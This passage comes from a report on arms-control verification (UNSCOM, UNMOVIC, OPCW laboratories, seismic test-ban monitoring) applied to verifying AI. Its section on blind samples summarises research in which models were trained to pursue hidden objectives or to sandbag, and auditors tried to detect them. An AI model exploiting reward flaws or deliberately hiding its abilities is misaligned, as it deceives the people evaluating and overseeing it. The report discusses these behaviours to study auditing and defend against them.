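| Full-time staff in Baghdad, October 1997 | 10 of 100 | Butler |
| Staff in New York, Baghdad and Bahrain, November 1997 | 14% of 180 | Butler |
| UNSCOM workers so far in 1997 | 32% | Aziz |
| A team Iraq objected to in January 1998 | 9 of 16 | British government |

Butler and Aziz could both have been right about the share of Americans in UNSCOM. Butler told an October briefing that UNSCOM used about 1,000 people a year, many of them on short assignments (United Nations, 1997). Fourteen per cent of the 180 staff is about 25 people. If 295 of the other 820 were also American, Americans would have made up 32 per cent of the 1,000. Butler said he had no idea how many of the 1,000 were American.

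The totals are also a poor measure of influence. Chileans were the largest group, at 22 per cent, because they ran the helicopters. The team that Iraq objected to in January 1998 had nine Americans, five Britons, an Australian and a Russian, according to Hansard (1998). Fourteen of its 16 members therefore came from two closely allied countries, although the British government pointed out that the team belonged to a larger operation with 44 people from 17 countries.

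### Iraq's ban on Americans

In *Letter dated 29 October 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, Hamdoon and Aziz (1997) told the Security Council that Iraq would no longer deal with UNSCOM's American staff and that those staff had a week to leave. Aziz argued that the United States wanted to overthrow Iraq's government and keep economic sanctions in place whatever Iraq did. Because the sanctions could not end until UNSCOM had verified Iraq's disarmament, he suspected the American staff of prolonging the work.

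Aziz also called the U-2 a spy plane and offered to replace it with an Iraqi aircraft or one from a neutral country. He invited every other member of the Security Council to send its own inspectors.

Butler suspended fieldwork, saying that no country had the right to choose its inspectors by nationality. In November he argued that honest scientists from any country would reach the same conclusions from the same data (United Nations, 1997). This was a good answer to the charge of biased findings, but it did not address spying, because inspectors could count missiles correctly and still tell their own governments where Iraq's troops were.

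Butler mocked Iraq for listing British, Canadian and Danish staff among the "Americans" it wanted to expel. But Aziz had also objected to people of other nationalities who, he claimed, carried out American policy. Iraq apparently cared about whom the inspectors served as well as their nationality. It may also have wanted to get rid of capable inspectors, since it still had not given a full account of its biological weapons.

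Iraq expelled the American inspectors on 13 November 1997, and Butler withdrew most of their colleagues. The Security Council condemned the expulsion, and the full team returned on 21 November. *Letter dated 22 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (Butler, 1997) reports that UNSCOM's advisory commissioners then recommended recruiting experts from more countries and giving all monitoring staff the same training. In January 1998 Iraq blocked a team of 16 led by Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer.

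### What the United States admitted about spying

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it, and Iraq did not let them back. Three weeks later, Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop in an effort to undermine Iraq's government. The claim about Annan came from unnamed confidants. His spokesman said Annan had no such evidence, and UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that it had ever spied for anybody, according to Global Policy Forum.

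The US government soon confirmed that it had collected intelligence through UNSCOM. In an operation known to UNSCOM's leaders, scanners picked up the radio messages that Iraqi officials used to organise the hiding of weapons. Some of the people hiding weapons also belonged to President Saddam Hussein's inner circle, so the United States learned about more than weapons. An American official called the extra information "a kind of windfall". One country could therefore gain military intelligence from an operation that UNSCOM considered part of its job.

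*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, March 1999) described a second operation, which the Americans had allegedly hidden from UNSCOM's chairmen. Inspectors used to drive out to collect tapes from UNSCOM's cameras at weapons plants and research sites, but in 1996 UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman's sources said the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas inside to intercept ordinary Iraqi army communications. UNSCOM's director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, clashed with the chief designer over the secrecy of the work, and Washington eventually recalled the colonel.

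This second operation remains a detailed allegation. Gellman relied on classified documents and unnamed officials, at least one of whom had direct knowledge. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman until 1997, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. The White House insisted that all US actions were to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. In January a senior official had denied putting American agents on UN teams, but in March government spokesmen would not repeat any categorical denial.

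If Gellman's sources were right, neither UNSCOM's chairmen nor the Iraqis who dismantled the stations found the antennas. That is a discouraging precedent for plans to attach monitoring devices to AI data centres, where a hidden component could be much smaller. Gellman did not suggest that the spying made UNSCOM's weapons findings wrong.

UNSCOM was already in trouble when the spying reports came out. Russia and China had called for Butler's replacement after the bombing, and France wanted inspections that did not depend on officials lent by governments, according to RFE/RL. So it is hard to say how much longer UNSCOM would have lasted without the spying scandal.

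### How UNMOVIC changed the rules

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999. UNMOVIC's chairman was Hans Blix, a Swede who had previously led the IAEA. Under a plan published in April 2000, the UN would employ and pay most of the staff (United Nations, 2000). The UN Charter forbade these employees to take instructions from any government. Experts paid by their own governments could help only in special circumstances and with Blix's approval.

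In October 2002 the British government thought that seven Britons were working full-time for UNMOVIC, but it could not be certain because UNMOVIC did not have to tell it whom it hired (Hansard, 2002). UNSCOM had also employed Britons, but London had chosen and paid many of them, which gave grounds for suspicion. By hiring inspectors itself, UNMOVIC could remove those grounds without excluding anyone for their nationality. An UNMOVIC contract could not stop an inspector from secretly reporting home, but a government could no longer openly recall one, as Washington had recalled a colonel.

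Intelligence could now flow only from governments to UNMOVIC. Governments gave it to Blix or to a single office there, which could ask them to clarify a tip but could not give them information from inspections in exchange. Some governments may have shared less as a result, since intelligence agencies usually expect something in return. UNMOVIC also bought commercial satellite images, which by 2003 could show details about 60 centimetres across, although it still used surveillance planes lent by governments.

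UNMOVIC built a roster of experts who had jobs elsewhere but could go to Iraq at short notice on UN contracts. Everyone on the roster first took a month-long course in weapons technology, inspection methods, safety and Iraqi sensitivities.

| Date | Professional staff at headquarters | Trained experts on the roster |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2000 | 43 from 20 countries | 23 |
| November 2001 | 46 of 24 nationalities | 180 of 36 nationalities |
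| May 2002 | — | About 230 |
| November 2002 | — | About 300 |
| Final report | — | 350 from more than 50 countries |

The fifth course, which ended in March 2002, had 54 participants of 28 nationalities, according to UNMOVIC (2002). The first five courses produced a roster of about 230 people, or 46 per course. At that rate, an AI verification body could train 300 inspectors in seven courses, whereas it would need 28 of the IAEA's introductory classes to train as many. But UNMOVIC's trainees were already experts in weapons or industry and needed to learn only how to inspect. The same approach might work for data-centre engineers, but a month would not be enough to teach an engineer to evaluate dangerous AI models.

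UNMOVIC had time for this because Iraq did not agree to admit its inspectors until September 2002, and inspections began only in late November. A body that had to start within two months, as UNSCOM did, would probably have to borrow staff too.

Wider recruitment did not increase the number of people who had made chemical or biological weapons, and UNMOVIC still struggled to find missile engineers, munitions specialists and experts in the fermenters used to grow bacteria. It kept only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff, and its field teams and report writers competed for the few veterans. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, complained that some Security Council members wanted to keep experienced inspectors out to placate Iraq.

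UNMOVIC believed that its mix of nationalities made it harder for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda. Iraq cooperated more than before, but American troops were also gathering near its borders, so the new recruitment policy cannot fully explain the change.

### The inspections of 2002–2003

Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which UN inspectors had not visited before. It had about 100 inspectors in Iraq, according to the Carnegie Endowment. They searched military bases, palaces, private farms and factories, and followed up tips from governments about underground plants and mobile laboratories. Blix told the Security Council in March that radar searches had found no underground facilities for chemical or biological weapons. According to Al-Bab, he said he would rather have twice as much good information about where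 to look than twice as many inspectors.

UNMOVIC found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and supervised the destruction of dozens of them. It did not conclude that Iraq had no other banned weapons, because it still could not account for some that Iraq claimed to have destroyed in 1991. On 28 February, UNMOVIC's *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003) called the results of disarmament "very limited so far". A government convinced that Iraq had hidden weapons could read that as evidence of continued deception, but the results would also have been limited if the weapons no longer existed.

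How much a government learned from an unsuccessful search depended on how likely it thought inspectors were to find hidden weapons. Suppose it was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had such weapons and thought inspectors had a 30 per cent chance of finding them. After the inspectors found nothing, it should still have been 86 per cent sure (0.63 ÷ 0.73). If it thought they had a 90 per cent chance, its confidence should have dropped to 47 per cent (0.09 ÷ 0.19). Iraq's success in hiding its biological programme until 1995 was a good reason to assume a lower chance of detection. More inspections could have raised that chance. UNMOVIC later argued that with more time it could have settled many of the open questions.

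The inspectors did not decide whether to go to war. The Security Council was divided, and the United States and Britain went to war without its agreement. Hatt (2001), who spent three years as a British UNSCOM commissioner, had already concluded in *Misunderestimated Arms Control* that UNSCOM worked less well once the Council showed that it was split, and eventually could not function coherently. Independent staff could make UNMOVIC's findings more credible, but governments could still act without waiting for more of them.

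After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched the country with no Iraqi government to obstruct it. In 2004 it reported that it had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, only a small number of old chemical munitions, and judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. By then the group was led by Duelfer, whom Iraq had distrusted at UNSCOM because he was American. His conclusions contradicted his own government's case for war, so it was much harder to accuse him of serving Washington.

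## The chemical weapons treaty's laboratories

Iraq's dispute with UNSCOM was largely about who the inspectors were. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) makes its inspectors' nationality matter less by sending the samples they collect to laboratories in different countries for analysis. The OPCW, based in The Hague, checks that its 193 member states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. It uses national laboratories, about two-thirds of which have a military or defence body in their names. The OPCW relies on them because it tests them regularly and never depends on just one.

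### From the site to two laboratories

*Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024) describes the route a sample takes. Inspectors collect it and can analyse some of it on site. They seal the rest and record everyone who handles it. The OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands replaces the labels with codes and sends portions to at least two designated laboratories, which have 15 days to report.

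Each laboratory also receives a blank and a control. The blank is similar material, such as soil, with nothing added. The control contains chemicals the OPCW added. If a laboratory finds a nerve agent in the blank, its equipment is probably contaminated. If it misses the chemicals in the control, a negative result on the real sample is only weak evidence that the sample is clean.

These checks catch carelessness better than dishonesty. A laboratory that received coded soil samples a week after a famous poisoning could probably guess from the contents which sample came from the scene. But a laboratory that hid its findings would have to hope that the other laboratory did the same, and the OPCW does not publish which laboratories work on a case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*.

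The OPCW's grade records indirectly show which laboratories receive real samples. Under its *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), a laboratory that analyses real samples and their controls well can receive an A in the next test without taking it. Between 2023 and 2025, 12 laboratories earned at least one A this way, including some in China, Iran and Brazil.

### The proficiency tests

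The OPCW holds two environmental proficiency tests a year. For each, one designated laboratory helps prepare the samples and another helps evaluate the results, and both jobs rotate. For the latest biomedical test, which uses a separate grading scheme for samples such as blood, the OPCW (2025) chose a British laboratory to help prepare the samples and a Chinese one to help evaluate the results.

In an environmental test, each participant receives six containers, which hold a sample, a blank and a control for each of two materials. It has to identify the chemicals, usually about seven, that the examiners added to the samples, and supply enough data to prove each identification.

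| Grade | Result |
|---|---|
| A | Proved every added chemical |
| B | Proved all but one |
| C | Proved more than half |
| D | Proved less than half |
| F | Reported a chemical that was not there or missed the deadline |

Reporting a chemical that is not in the sample lowers a laboratory's grade more than missing one that is. To be designated, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and either three As or two As and a B in its last three tests. It must then take a test or help run one at least once a year, unless it is exempt because of its work on real samples.

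With seven chemicals in each test, a laboratory can miss only one of the 21 chemicals in three tests. If it had a 90 per cent chance of proving the presence of each chemical, it would meet that standard only 36 per cent of the time (0.9²¹ + 21 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁰), even if it never reported a false positive. With a 99 per cent chance, it would succeed 98 per cent of the time.

The next table combines the results of the 57th test, published in August 2025 (OPCW, 2025), and the 58th, published in March 2026 (OPCW, 2026). "Listed" laboratories are those in the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024). The table leaves out trial participants and the laboratories that helped run the tests.

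| Grade | 57th test, listed | 57th test, others | 58th test, listed | 58th test, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Thirteen of 17 participants got a C or worse in the 57th test, compared with five of 25 in the 58th. Different laboratories took part, so the 57th was not necessarily that much harder. Still, five of the eight listed laboratories that took it did badly, which suggests that experienced chemists also found it difficult.

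At least 11 of the 16 laboratories that submitted reports in the 57th test missed the same chemical. Most of the 11 were not designated, but three were on the 2024 list. If the OPCW had picked two of the 16 at random, there would have been a 46 per cent chance that both had missed the chemical (11/16 × 10/15). Two laboratories can therefore agree that a sample is clean because both fail to detect the same chemical.

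### Where the designated laboratories are

In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, according to its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). It had suspended four of them and could not send them real samples. Judging by the grades, the four are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania.

| Regional group | Designated | Share | Not suspended |
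|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 14 | 48% | 14 |
| Asia | 10 | 34% | 8 |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 14% | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | 3% | 1 |
| Africa | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The Western group, which includes the United States, Australia and Türkiye, has 56 per cent of the laboratories that the OPCW can currently use, and 169 of the 193 member states have no designated laboratory. But no country has more than two. The United States, China, India, Russia and South Korea have two each, and together they have about a third of the total. The concentration index is about 0.05, close to that of the IAEA's professional staff and far below the 0.53 for the large AI safety organisations.

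That spread is useful in a dispute between rivals. If the OPCW excluded every laboratory in Russia and NATO countries, it could still choose from 11 laboratories that are not suspended. They are in Australia, Brazil, China, India, Iran, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland.

### Why so few countries have one

A designated laboratory needs several kinds of mass spectrometer, instruments that identify a chemical from the masses of its molecules and their fragments. It also needs chemists who can prepare dirty samples without destroying the evidence. Bekiroğlu Ataş says one or two of the chemicals in a test are often missing from the reference databases, so chemists can't identify them by looking up a match.

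Finding a chemical is often easier than proving what it is. Of the eight laboratories that got a B in the 58th test, seven reported all seven chemicals but lacked enough data for one. Hungary's laboratory also reported all seven, but it got a D because it could not prove the identity of any of them.

A pure reference sample makes the proof much easier, but the treaty restricts how much of the most dangerous chemicals a country may hold and requires advance notice before one country transfers them to another. Defence laboratories that already develop protective equipment are more likely to have the permits, the chemicals and people trained to handle them.

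They also have a reason to keep paying. In Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, the chief scientist of Britain's defence laboratory calls its designated laboratory a "sovereign capability". Britain would want the skill even if the OPCW never sent it a sample. A country with no chemical defence programme would be buying the equipment, and using its chemists' time on a test every year, largely for the OPCW's benefit. The OPCW's governing council called the compulsory tests "a significant burden" on laboratories that were already analysing real samples.

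### Helping new laboratories qualify

The OPCW began helping Algeria's police laboratory, the National Institute of Criminalistics and Criminology, in 2014 (OPCW, 2024). OPCW experts assessed the laboratory and drew up a plan. The laboratory's scientists trained for the tests and spent time at Finland's designated laboratory, and in 2023 the European Union paid for a partnership with Germany's. The Algerian laboratory got a D on the tests in 2021, a B in 2022 and two As in 2023. In April 2024 it became the first in Africa to gain designation since 2006.

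The laboratory did not keep its designation for long. In the 57th test it identified six of the seven chemicals but also reported one that was not present, so it received an F. By March 2026 it was no longer on the OPCW's list. The list does not include reasons for removal, but the F is the most likely one, since a laboratory can lose its designation for failing a test.

In 2021, a Brazilian army laboratory became the first in Latin America to gain designation, after the region received similar help from the OPCW, and it has kept that status. Türkiye's laboratory took its first test in 2017 and gained designation in 2024, but Bekiroğlu Ataş does not credit an OPCW programme. These histories suggest that a country starting with a competent chemistry laboratory should allow seven to ten years to gain designation.

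Other African laboratories have come closer. Britain has funded training for candidates in Africa and Latin America since 2019, including a course for 13 people from Kenyan and Nigerian laboratories (OPCW, 2022). In March 2024, chemists from the same two countries spent a week at the OPCW's Centre for Chemistry and Technology (OPCW, 2024). The centre, which opened near The Hague in 2023, gives the OPCW a modern laboratory and a place to train visiting chemists.

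Nigeria's laboratory improved from a C in the 57th test to a B in the 58th, when South Africa's also got a B. Each then needed As in its next two tests to qualify. A Moroccan police laboratory proved the presence of all seven chemicals as a trial participant, but trial results do not count. Kenya's laboratory proved three, and Tanzania's reported six but proved none.

The OPCW's wider Africa programme trains far more people. It ran 58 activities for about 850 participants from 46 countries in the year to May 2025, according to the OPCW's *The Programme to Strengthen Cooperation with Africa on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). Most studied subjects such as customs controls, treaty legislation and treating casualties. This training helps governments comply with the treaty and respond to an attack, but few of the participants could check another laboratory's results.

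Latecomers may have a better chance in a new field such as toxin analysis. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) published the results of its second trial test for biological toxins, which focused on ricin. It had begun exercises on these toxins in 2016 but still had no official test ten years later. In October it invited African scientists to apply for a research fellowship in toxin analysis at the technology centre, according to Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*. The fellowship could give them experience before official tests start.

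### Did the laboratories settle the Salisbury dispute?

In March 2018 a nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Skripal was a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. Britain's designated laboratory at Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. The British government blamed Russia, which denied involvement and had no reason to accept a British defence laboratory's findings.

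Britain asked the OPCW to check its identification of the chemical. An OPCW team collected its own samples in Salisbury and took blood from the two Skripals and a police officer who had also fallen ill. It also obtained portions of the British samples for comparison. On 12 April the OPCW announced that its designated laboratories had confirmed Britain's identification.

Two days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the Swiss laboratory at Spiez had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent that he associated with NATO countries. He was quoting from what he described as the laboratory's confidential findings. The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied on 18 April that the chemical in question, an ingredient of BZ called 3-quinuclidinol, came from the control. The OPCW had added it to check the laboratory's work, and it had nothing to do with Salisbury. (The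 same chemical was one of the seven in the 57th proficiency test.)

Finding the chemical in the control sample was a sign that the Swiss chemists had done their job. But because the control's contents were secret, Lavrov could present the finding as evidence of a cover-up, and Spiez could not explain it without breaking confidentiality. The OPCW could have reduced this risk by giving governments a sealed description of the controls before the analysis and opening it when the results were released.

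The laboratories gave other governments good reason to believe that the poison was a Novichok without having to trust Porton Down. Russia still did not accept the British account. The tests could not establish that Russia was responsible, because a chemical's identity does not show who used it. Britain based that accusation partly on intelligence, which other countries could not check in a laboratory.

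### Blind samples for AI evaluators

For an AI evaluator, the equivalent of a spiked sample is a model in which an examiner has planted a behaviour, and the blank would be a similar model without it. The evaluators would receive both under code names and have to say which was which, what the behaviour was and how they knew.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automated scoring systems that developers use in training. For example, it might add chocolate to an unsuitable recipe because it had learned that the scoring system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that succeeded had access to its weights and training data, while the team that failed could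 only send it messages.

Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), a single agent solved it 13 per cent of the time, and a system that combined many agents' findings did so 42 per cent of the time.

The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities by deliberately doing badly under certain conditions, and the other team could not reliably tell them from honest models. Briefly training a model on a correct answer restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so it could have led the second team to accuse an innocent developer, a mistake that would earn an F under the OPCW's rules.

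This kind of exam would have a known right answer, which the joint tests by government institutes lack. The examiner would measure a model's ability, train the model to hide it, and then compare each team's answer with the original score.

Such an exam would also be fairly cheap to run in many countries. Suppose an examiner sent each team six models and tossed a coin to decide whether to plant a behaviour in each. A team that guessed would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right. If the examiner started with models that anyone can download, a team in Nairobi or Buenos Aires could take the exam on rented chips without any developer's permission. An American institute could plant the behaviours and a Chinese one could mark the answers, much as British and Chinese chemists share the work on the biomedical test. However, these three published experiments tested auditing methods, and none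 compared or certified evaluators from rival states.

Good marks in an AI exam would mean less than they do in chemistry. A nerve agent's breakdown product is the same molecule whether it comes from an examiner or an attack, but a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that develops by accident in ordinary training. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, found that the difficulty of detecting a behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. An exam would therefore need many kinds of planted behaviour, and examiners would have to keep inventing new ones as teams learned the old ones.

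The Anthropic experiment also suggests that access can matter as much as skill. A team might pass the exam with access to a model's internal numbers, then fail a real inspection because the developer allowed it only to send the model messages. The examiners could hold a separate exam for each level of access, so that governments would know how much to trust a finding made with the access a developer had allowed.

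## Seismologists and the nuclear test ban

A large underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so a station in Norway can record a test in Kazakhstan without the host's permission. Chemical weapons laboratories, by contrast, can analyse a sample only after an inspector has collected it. American and Soviet experts still argued for decades about what seismic recordings showed, partly for reasons that had little to do with seismology. Most countries can now study the same data, so the test ban is a good case for asking whether shared evidence makes the nationality of those checking it matter less.

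### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Most earthquakes happen when two blocks of rock slide past each other. The movement pushes the ground towards some seismic stations, pulls it away from others, and sends strong waves along the Earth's surface. An underground explosion pushes outwards in every direction. It produces strong P waves, the compression waves that reach a station first, but comparatively weak surface waves. Depth also helps distinguish the two, because some earthquakes begin 50 kilometres down, deeper than anyone can bury a bomb.

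These clues usually agree for a large event. For a small one, the surface waves may disappear into the background noise, and a country could muffle its explosion further by setting it off in a large cavity. An analyst then has to judge whether the event was an explosion.

In July 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to discuss how to police a test ban. Britain proposed up to 170 monitoring posts, which would identify 90 per cent of earthquakes at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that the Soviets estimated 20 such cases a year and the Americans 100, figures that imply an annual total of either 200 or 1,000 earthquakes of that strength. Each estimate suited its government, since Moscow wanted few inspections and Washington wanted more. The two governments were still negotiating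 the number in 1963.

American officials also made scientific errors of their own. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear tests, announced that no station more than 400 kilometres away had detected its 1957 Rainier test. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres, based on a recording from Alaska. That recording contained many other signals of about the same size, so the new figure was doubtful too.

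### Did the Soviet Union break the 150-kiloton limit?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They did not ratify it until 1990, but both said they were keeping to the limit. Seismic stations around the world could easily detect explosions of that size, so the dispute was over how big they were.

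Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude:

magnitude = A + B × log₁₀(yield in kilotons) + site correction

Seismologists work out A and B from past explosions of known yield. The site correction matters because hot rock deep under Nevada weakens P waves, while the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan lets more of their energy through. A Soviet explosion therefore looks larger than an identical one in Nevada. The United States saw the same effect in 1965, when it exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

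In 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force accepted that Soviet tests needed a correction. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine 1993), the panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to be sure of not underestimating Soviet yields. The US government kept its values of A and B secret, but if the right correction was 0.4 and B was 0.75, half the correction would leave an error of 0.2. A legal 150-kiloton test would then look like one of 277 kilotons (150 × 10^(0.2/0.75)).

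During the 1980s, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to allow for geology. With the best available correction, a few tests still came out above the limit, but no more than random error would produce if every test had been legal.

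Officials made the uncertainty sound worse than it was. The standard method was accurate to within a factor of two, and a Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and about the same chance of measuring 600 or more, so a country planning to cheat could not count on an error in its favour. Seismologists could also reduce the uncertainty by combining independent measurements. Measurements from three kinds of wave, each accurate to within a factor of two, give a combined estimate accurate to within a factor of about 1.5 (2^(1/√3)).

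Americans argued both sides of this dispute, so nationality does not explain who believed what. Van der Vink and Paine point instead to a conflict of interest, because the institutions that decided whether a treaty was verifiable also opposed further limits on testing. Van der Vink and Paine had interests too, since Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for a test ban and van der Vink worked for a consortium that ran seismic stations. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which had no such stake, also found no technical basis for the charge of Soviet violations.

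### The Group of Scientific Experts

Seismologists from both sides of the Cold War designed a monitoring system together while governments argued. Two Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, had concluded that occasional meetings of experts would never produce such a system. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created an ad hoc Group of Scientific Experts to specify the stations, communications and data centres that a test ban would need. The group worked under a series of mandates and met for the last time in August 1996.

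Experts from 27 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, India, Pakistan, Egypt, Nigeria and Peru, attended at least one of the first four sessions, although the Soviet Union missed the first. By 1984 the number of countries had reached 30, according to the Conference on Disarmament, and a Chinese expert was attending by 1986. The group adopted its reports by consensus, so they could include a design only if neither American nor Soviet seismologists objected.

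The group ran three large trials, mostly using natural earthquakes. Nobody had to reveal a weapons secret to take part.

The first trial ran from 15 October to 15 December 1984 (North and Basham, 1985, *Canadian Contributions to the Group of Seismic Experts*). Analysts at each station measured each wave's arrival time and strength, then sent the figures over the weather services' network. Experimental data centres combined them to locate each event. The technology of the time could handle these summaries, but a foreign colleague who doubted an analyst's reading could not check it against the original trace.

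In the second trial, from April to June 1991, the group also exchanged the seismic traces themselves. The Conference on Disarmament reported that 34 countries and 60 stations took part and exchanged data covering 42 days. Data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, processed the results, so each superpower had a centre in its own territory.

The third trial began in January 1995 and replaced the four centres with a single prototype in Arlington. More than 50 countries ran stations, supplied data or sent staff. In its second year, 43 primary and 87 auxiliary stations were contributing. By the time the prototype closed in February 2000, its analysts had catalogued 99,212 events, or more than 50 a day. The Conference on Disarmament heard that the trial had shown the design was workable. The design had one international centre, about 50 primary and 100 to 150 auxiliary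 stations, and a data centre in each participating country. The treaty's network has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations.

The trials also trained scientists from many countries at the Arlington centre. Some of them later joined the permanent organisation in Vienna, which inherited the software. By the time the treaty existed, the organisation could recruit from a community that had worked together for 20 years.

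But the group could not make governments want a ban, and negotiations did not open until 1994, 18 years after it first met. Its work also did not stop the American accusations about Soviet yields, because it had no mandate to judge individual tests.

### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) states that the project's main purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The US government was not involved, according to the Los Angeles Times article *3 Nuclear Monitoring Sites in U.S. Proposed for Soviets*.

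Researchers from three American universities set up the first station in Kazakhstan on 9 July, six weeks after the agreement. They had no nuclear tests to record, because the Soviet Union had suspended testing the year before. They could still measure the background noise, which determines how small an explosion a station can detect.

The project showed that the Soviet Union would admit American scientists and their instruments to a region it had kept closed. It did not show that the stations would detect a secret test, and it did not change the administration's position. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 official American stations in the Soviet Union. The administration rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from the country.

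The private arrangement nevertheless led to a larger one in April 1988, when the US Geological Survey, an American university consortium and the Soviet Academy began a joint programme. By about 1993 it had 11 stations running in the former Soviet Union. A similar number of stations in the United States sent data to Russia.

### The joint experiment of 1988

The two governments ran their own experiment in 1988. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from their nuclear weapons laboratories had met in Geneva the year before to help settle the argument over how to measure yields. They agreed that each country would explode a bomb at its own test site, one in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan, and that both countries would measure the yield at each site.

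The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The method needs careful preparation, since misjudging the distance between the cable and the bomb by one metre can change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

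At the Nevada test, CORRTEX reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. Soviet seismologists estimated 140, using the distant measurements that American officials had called unreliable. The American ambassador said the test was clearly below 150. All three claims could have been made honestly, because CORRTEX had an uncertainty of about 30 per cent. But the United States was now asking for the same allowance for error that it had refused the Soviet Union.

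The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the experiment with bringing about the threshold treaty's ratification in December 1990. The experiment let weapons scientists on each side test the other's methods, and the Soviet Union handed over the yields of five past tests. It did little to help verify a complete ban, however, because nobody can lower a cable beside a bomb that a country is testing in secret. One former Pentagon official wrote that some colleagues liked CORRTEX, the cable method, because time spent on it delayed a ban.

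Outside scientists learned less than they might have because the US government refused to release the Soviet yields, even though, according to van der Vink and Paine, Moscow had agreed to their publication. A Soviet journal then published the yields of many other tests. A Norwegian station had recorded four of them, and its measurements matched the published yields to within 30 per cent. Four explosions are a small sample, but the measurements provided a check on the Soviet figures that did not depend on either superpower's weapons laboratories.

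### How the test-ban system shares data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. By July 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation preparing to verify it. The treaty is still not in force because nine countries whose ratification it requires have yet to ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until all nine ratify, nobody can demand an on-site inspection, but the monitoring network already operates.

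The next table gives its progress at the end of 2025, from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Stations | What they detect | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves through the ground, sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same, for more detail on an event | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
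| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |

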